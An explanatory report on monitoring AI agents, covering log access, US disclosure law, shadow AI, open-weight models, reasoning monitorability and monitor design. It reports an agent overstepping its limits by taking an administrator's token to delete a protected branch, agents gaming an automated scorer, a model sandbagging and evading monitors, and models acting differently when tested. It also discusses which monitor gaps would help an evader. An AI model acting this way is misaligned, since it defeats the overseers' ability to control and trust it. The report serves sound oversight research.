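Whoever holds the records has to decide who may see them. Chan and colleagues propose adjusting the granularity and quantity of access separately. *Granularity* is the amount of detail a person sees in the records, which can be aggregated into statistics, stripped of identities or fully identifiable. *Quantity* is the number of records a person may see, which could be all of them, only those that match an approved search, or only particular records requested for a compelling reason.

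Separating the two allows arrangements that a single scale of openness would miss. A researcher who studies how often agents fail may need statistics on every session but no individual one. An investigator of the payments-retry deletion needs every detail of one session and nothing about the rest. The arrangements already in use combine the two in different ways:

| Who looks | Granularity | Quantity |
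|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reviewers under the 30-day rule | Full text | Mainly conversations that software has flagged |
| OpenAI's staff under Private Safety Processing | Category and severity only | Flagged activity only |
| Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers | Text after automatic removal of identities | Conversations chosen for rating |
| METR's investigators after the Hugging Face attack | Full transcripts with the agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts from one incident |

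Chan and colleagues want anyone who sees the records to have only the access that a legitimate purpose requires. For investigations of a particular user, they suggest releasing identifiable records only after the investigator shows a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves. They accept that some regulators routinely need identities. The US regulator of futures markets, for example, collects personal information on traders above a certain volume so it can add up one person's activity across several brokers. For agents, the equivalent might be identifying anyone who runs thousands of them at once, but not the ordinary user of one.

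METR's investigation shows how much outsiders can learn from a narrow set of records when they see them in full detail. It also avoided the hardest privacy question, because the transcripts came from OpenAI's own research runs and not from customers. Anthropic planned a similar review with METR of three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The new storage arrangements could make it harder for outside evaluators to examine how agents behave for customers. A provider can't show an evaluator logs it doesn't hold, so the evaluator would have to ask each customer, and customers with something to hide could refuse.

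### What US law lets providers disclose

Records can also leave the company through the police or the courts. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that the US Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' own access to their users' communications, with broad exceptions. A provider may read messages with the user's consent, in the ordinary course of business, or to protect its rights and property. Most companies seek consent through their privacy policies, though critics often question whether that is legally sufficient.

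A provider may give communications to the police if they present proper legal process, or in an emergency if it reasonably believes that somebody is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. A provider whose monitor found an agent helping its user plan a murder could therefore call the police that day, but would have no clear duty to do so. A plan to cheat on taxes would not meet the emergency test. A company that receives only a category and a severity level could tell the police little about what the user had written.

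US providers must report any child sexual abuse material they detect to a national centre, but they don't have to search for it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. Courts have upheld the reporting duty because companies remain free not to search. If a law required AI providers to search every conversation, a court might treat those searches as government searches.

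De Mello Barreto argues that if companies only have a duty to report what they find, they may choose to find less. Javadi and colleagues had the same worry about European liability rules. De Mello Barreto therefore considers a duty to keep certain records, modelled on the US law that makes banks record transactions and report large ones. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and gave the government no direct access to the records without legal process.

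Conversations with an AI system can be much more intimate than bank records, and US courts have become more protective of digital data. In *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case about mobile phone location records, the Supreme Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered, and whether their collection was inescapable and automatic. De Mello Barreto thought in March 2025 that inescapable and automatic collection was the weakest of these grounds for protecting AI conversations, because people still chose to type each question. Always-on agents weaken that argument, since they can act and leave records while their users sleep.

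He sketches what a more careful law might contain. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon. Providers would not hand over unflagged conversations in bulk and would delete the data after a fixed time. The police could not use it for lesser offences. Independent boards would check that the scanning didn't expand, and people whose data was misused could sue. These limits address much of the surveillance objection, but they also exclude most of the violations that concern an agent's user or employer. The scans would not cover a deleted branch or a disclosed home address, so the deployer or the customer would still need its own monitor.

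Providers could also avoid the dispute by making their systems harder to monitor. De Mello Barreto mentions models that run on the user's own device and a form of encryption that lets a model compute on data without decrypting it. Investigators would then usually have to obtain the device to learn what had happened.

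## Evasion by users and by AI systems

Users who evade monitoring mostly do so by moving their work to tools that aren't monitored, which lowers coverage. For example, someone who runs a model on their own device may want to keep medical questions private or may be planning a crime, and in both cases no provider sees what the agent does. An AI system can rarely leave, but it may act or write in ways that a monitor fails to recognise, which lowers recall. These problems need different remedies, since a better approved tool may bring an employee back but won't stop a model from hiding its reasoning.

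### Unapproved AI tools at work

Many people avoid monitoring simply because another tool is more convenient. Suppose the developer in the clean-up session finds the company's approved agent slow and pastes the code into a personal chatbot account. The developer isn't trying to hide anything, but the company's monitor no longer sees the work. Companies call this *shadow AI*. (Something similar happens inside approved tools when users bypass permission prompts.)

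Estimates of how many employees use unapproved AI tools at work range from a third to nearly nine in ten, largely because the surveys count different things. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations and found that up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department (HRD, *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*). In a BlackFog survey of 2,000 British and American employees, 49% used AI tools their employer had not approved (Williams, 2026, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*). *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) gives a figure of two thirds. The highest figure comes from a Gartner survey of 12,004 people in 40 countries. Among employees with access to their company's AI tools, 88% also used personal ones for work (Dynamic Business). Some employers allow this, so not all of the 88% were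 breaking rules.

These figures are self-reported, and several of the companies behind them sell products that promise to solve the problem. But even the lowest estimate suggests that a large minority of employees do some AI work that a monitor built into the approved tools would miss. That work can involve sensitive information. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* describes a poll of 6,500 people in which 43% said they gave AI tools sensitive work information without their employer's knowledge.

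Poor approved tools seem to be a common reason for using unapproved ones. The Journal of Accountancy cites a survey in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Some people may also use unapproved tools because they dislike being watched. Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 65% of decision-makers used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of more junior employees. The decision-makers were also more likely to believe that their organisation monitored AI use. Some may have avoided the approved tools to keep their names out of the records, but senior staff may also just have more freedom to choose their tools.

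Bans don't seem to work very well. Nearly a third of employees in the same survey said they would keep using AI tools even if the rules forbade it and they could face discipline. Another 14% or so didn't know whether the tools they used were approved, and a clear list of approved tools would help them more than stricter monitoring. In the survey the Journal of Accountancy cites, 57% of those who used unapproved tools said their direct manager knew.

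### Users who intend to evade

A user planning a violation may change providers after a ban, use several providers at once or spread one task over many accounts. A provider can sometimes link accounts on its own service, but it can't see what the same person does on a competitor's. If each provider's monitor acts only after ten suspicious requests, someone who sends six to each of three providers stays below the limit at all three.

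For this reason, de Mello Barreto favours a central system through which developers could warn one another about attacks, including failed ones. He points to California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

Sharing warnings would also spread mistakes. Most raw flags are false alarms when violations are rare, so an innocent user flagged by one company could lose access to every provider. Providers would have to investigate before sharing a name, and investigating is harder when the customer holds the logs.

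### The open-weight alternative

A user can also avoid monitored services by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. No deployer can then read the sessions, and the user can remove the model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

A user who switches to an open-weight model mainly gives up some capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5's 150. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

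Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give similar estimates, though the gap looks wider for cyberattacks and cyberdefence. The Decoder reports AISI's figures in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

| Estimate | Capability measured | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
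| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with secret questions. The strongest open-weight models also need expensive machines, which most users would have to rent. Someone who uses only an ordinary home computer gives up more capability, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards caught up with the frontier within a year.

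For most purposes, being a few months behind matters little. If the four-month lag still holds in December 2026, the best open-weight models are about as good as the closed models of August, which could already clean up a software project or sell a keyboard. An ordinary user might miss the convenience of a commercial service more than the extra capability. For someone planning harm, the lag matters only if the plan needs abilities that only the newest models have. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and warns that once a developer releases a dangerous open-weight model, the risk of misuse is permanent. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could already turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

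Most people who run open-weight models have legitimate reasons, including the privacy concerns that customers raised about retention. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company can also run its own monitor on an open-weight agent, but nobody can make a malicious user run one.

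### Monitoring through compute and tool providers

Chan and colleagues consider how to gain any visibility into agents that no deployer runs, and identify two kinds of company that such agents may still depend on.

The first is the compute provider, which rents out the machines. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing, and a large cloud company can usually supply it more cheaply than users can by buying hardware. A provider that notices a very large deployment and can tell that it consists of agents could ask the customer to prove that it keeps logs or has a real-time monitor. The provider wouldn't need to read the sessions itself. This check would miss a single agent on a laptop, and sealed hardware might hide what a rented machine is running, but not how much computing it does.

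The second is the provider of a tool or service an agent wants to use, such as a bank, a shop or the site that hosts a company's code. It could refuse agents that carry no identifier from a trusted deployer. In the clean-up session, the code host could have refused to delete a protected branch for an unidentified agent, even one with an administrator's token. An agent may get around such a rule by using the service as a person would, so Chan and colleagues suggest tools for detecting disguised agents, or proof of human identity for high-risk actions. Agents might learn to fake that proof, and people would have to identify themselves more often. Still, many users would probably accept identifiers, because agents can use interfaces built for software more easily than websites made for people.

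Both proposals carry serious risks:

- Compute providers could infer sensitive facts about their customers. A handful of companies dominate the market, so watching their customers would amount to watching much of society, and attackers might steal what weakly protected companies collect.
- If the useful services accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would have to use those deployers, even ones that log far too much or don't support the user's language. The market could become more concentrated, and a failure at one deployer would then affect more people.

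Chan and colleagues would therefore start with voluntary standards. Malicious users would ignore these, but the standards would show where identifiers are worth the trouble. They suggest free, open-source software for adding identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Services could require identifiers only for dangerous activities, such as work with pathogens. Alternatively, services could refuse nobody, and courts could consider identifiers and logs when deciding who is liable for harm.

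These measures seem best suited to large operations and high-risk services. For one person running one agent at home, the bank or code host may be the only other party that could notice a violation.

### Overeager agents and agents that conceal

An AI system that gets around a restriction may be overeager to finish its task, or it may be trying to hide what it does from its overseers. The agent that took an administrator's token to delete payments-retry was overeager. It was trying to finish the clean-up, and it wrote its excuse where any monitor could read it. An agent trying to hide its actions would leave the token out of its written reasoning, or behave well only while it believed somebody was watching.

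Plenty of evidence shows overeager behaviour in real use. OpenAI's monitor caught coding agents used by its staff working around restrictions, and Anthropic's incident log contains similar cases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify. Many aimed to deceive the automated scorer, but they did not try to disguise their reasoning from people.

Evidence that models can hide misconduct from a monitor comes mostly from tests in which researchers told them to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. These results do not show that the model is inclined to do either. The same document reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor,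 GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

The number of flags depends on both the number of violations and the share of them that the monitor catches. If a monitor that relies on written reasoning caught 80% of Sol's violations but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags for the same number of violations. Astra also does better on OpenAI's other alignment tests, so the improvement is probably real, but the flags alone can't show how large it is.

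### Less readable reasoning

In March, an OpenAI researcher defended the company's monitor partly on the grounds that models had little control over their written reasoning, or chain of thought. Six months later, that defence looks much weaker. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Astra is also less likely to write down anything incriminating. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misconduct from what it reads.

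OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that has to write out its steps still reveals them. But better models can do harder tasks without writing out their steps.

Part of the worry is that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without written reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by the effect on Astra itself, because competitors might take the technique much further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that monitorability has "no good substitute now", according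 to the publication Transformer.

Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned this in its reasoning much more often than Sol did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, from *oversight gaming*, in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. OpenAI can count only what the model writes, so its counts would miss a model that thinks about its graders without writing it down.

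If an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test, the recall measured in any staged test may not hold in real use. Planting realistic test cases in ordinary traffic, as Anthropic did with its testers' permission prompts, would help only as long as the agent can't tell them from real ones.

### How designers respond

One response is to judge an agent by its actions and ignore its explanations, as auto mode's classifier does. The agent then can't persuade the monitor with its explanations, and the monitor works just as well when the agent's reasoning becomes harder to read. But auto mode's misses show how hard it is, without context, to judge whether an action was permitted. Actions also reveal little when the misconduct is an omission, since a model that deliberately does badly on a test looks just like one that can't do better.

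Designers can also use several different monitors. If two monitors each catch 83% of violations and their misses are independent, together they will catch 97%. The false-positive rate would roughly double, from 0.4% to 0.8% for monitors like auto mode's. But two models trained in the same way may miss the same violations, in which case the second adds little. An older model is less likely to share a new model's faults, but it may be unable to interpret what the new model is doing.

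If a deployer keeps logs on a machine the agent can't reach, it can search old sessions again once it learns what to look for, though the logs don't stop evasion.

High coverage matters more against evasion than against accidents, because a person or agent trying to avoid a monitor will look for what it doesn't cover. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, by its own staff and by customers. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new safeguards until teams made it comply. OpenAI says monitoring customers' use takes significant computing power, so a smaller deployer might not be able to afford it. The monitoring covers only OpenAI's own service, so a customer can avoid it by moving to an open-weight model.

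OpenAI concludes from its results that it needs ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning. Probes might be one, since they measure internal activations, but the published results for Anthropic's probe concern dangerous conversations, not a model that hides its aims.

### Whether to publish monitoring rates

When OpenAI announced that its monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, one commenter in the online discussion questioned whether it should have published the figure. The commenter argued that models learn from public text, so a future model that was trying to evade its monitors and could plan far ahead might use published rates to decide when misconduct was worth the risk. But the commenter also acknowledged that a model that capable would probably assume somebody was watching everything, and so would learn little from the figure.

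The OpenAI researcher replied that other laboratories seemed to monitor less, and that making monitoring an industry norm mattered more than keeping the rate secret. Publishing the rate also lets outsiders ask what it leaves out, such as research runs.

It seems better to publish overall coverage, particularly when it is high, since a high known rate can also deter people. Publishing details of the gaps is riskier. OpenAI disclosed that the uncovered traffic came mainly from customised and local setups, which is more useful to an evader than the percentage. A list of the kinds of violation a monitor usually misses would be similarly useful. But customers can't judge a monitor without knowing its miss rate, and a company can use secrecy to hide a bad one. Outside auditors could see the details while the public sees the totals, if the auditors are free to say when the totals are misleading.

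### When heavier monitoring catches less

Heavier monitoring can raise recall and still catch fewer violations, because some people respond by leaving. The share of all violations that a monitor catches is

*total detection = coverage × recall*

where coverage here means the share of violations that happen where the monitor can see them. Take an invented company where people and agents commit 100 violations a month. A light monitor reads actions and stores little. A heavy one stores every session in full, with the user's name, and interrupts more often.

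| | Coverage | Recall | Total detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 95% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Heavy monitoring, few people leave | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |
| Heavy monitoring, many people leave | 70% | 90% | 63% |

The heavy monitor catches more than the light one only while its coverage stays above about 74% (66.5 ÷ 90). If its advantage comes from reading the chain of thought, that threshold would rise when models reveal less there. With recall down to 75%, for example, it would need coverage of almost 89%.

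The people who leave may also be the ones who commit the violations. Suppose the heavy monitor drives away only another 5% of the company's AI activity, but that 5% contains 30 of the 100 violations. Coverage measured by activity falls from 95% to 90%, but only 65 violations remain within the monitor's coverage. It catches about 58 of them, not the 81 the company might expect from the activity figure.

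It is unclear how many people leave because of monitoring. The surveys suggest that many employees use other tools because those tools are better, and would do so under a light monitor too. The strongest evidence that users respond to monitoring itself comes from the businesses that refused Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, and they had specific objections to who held the data.

A monitor that drives away a thief protects the provider's own service, but it does less for everyone else if the thief switches to an open-weight model. He then loses only the extra help that the provider's newer model could have given him, and after a few months an open-weight model can probably give him that help too.
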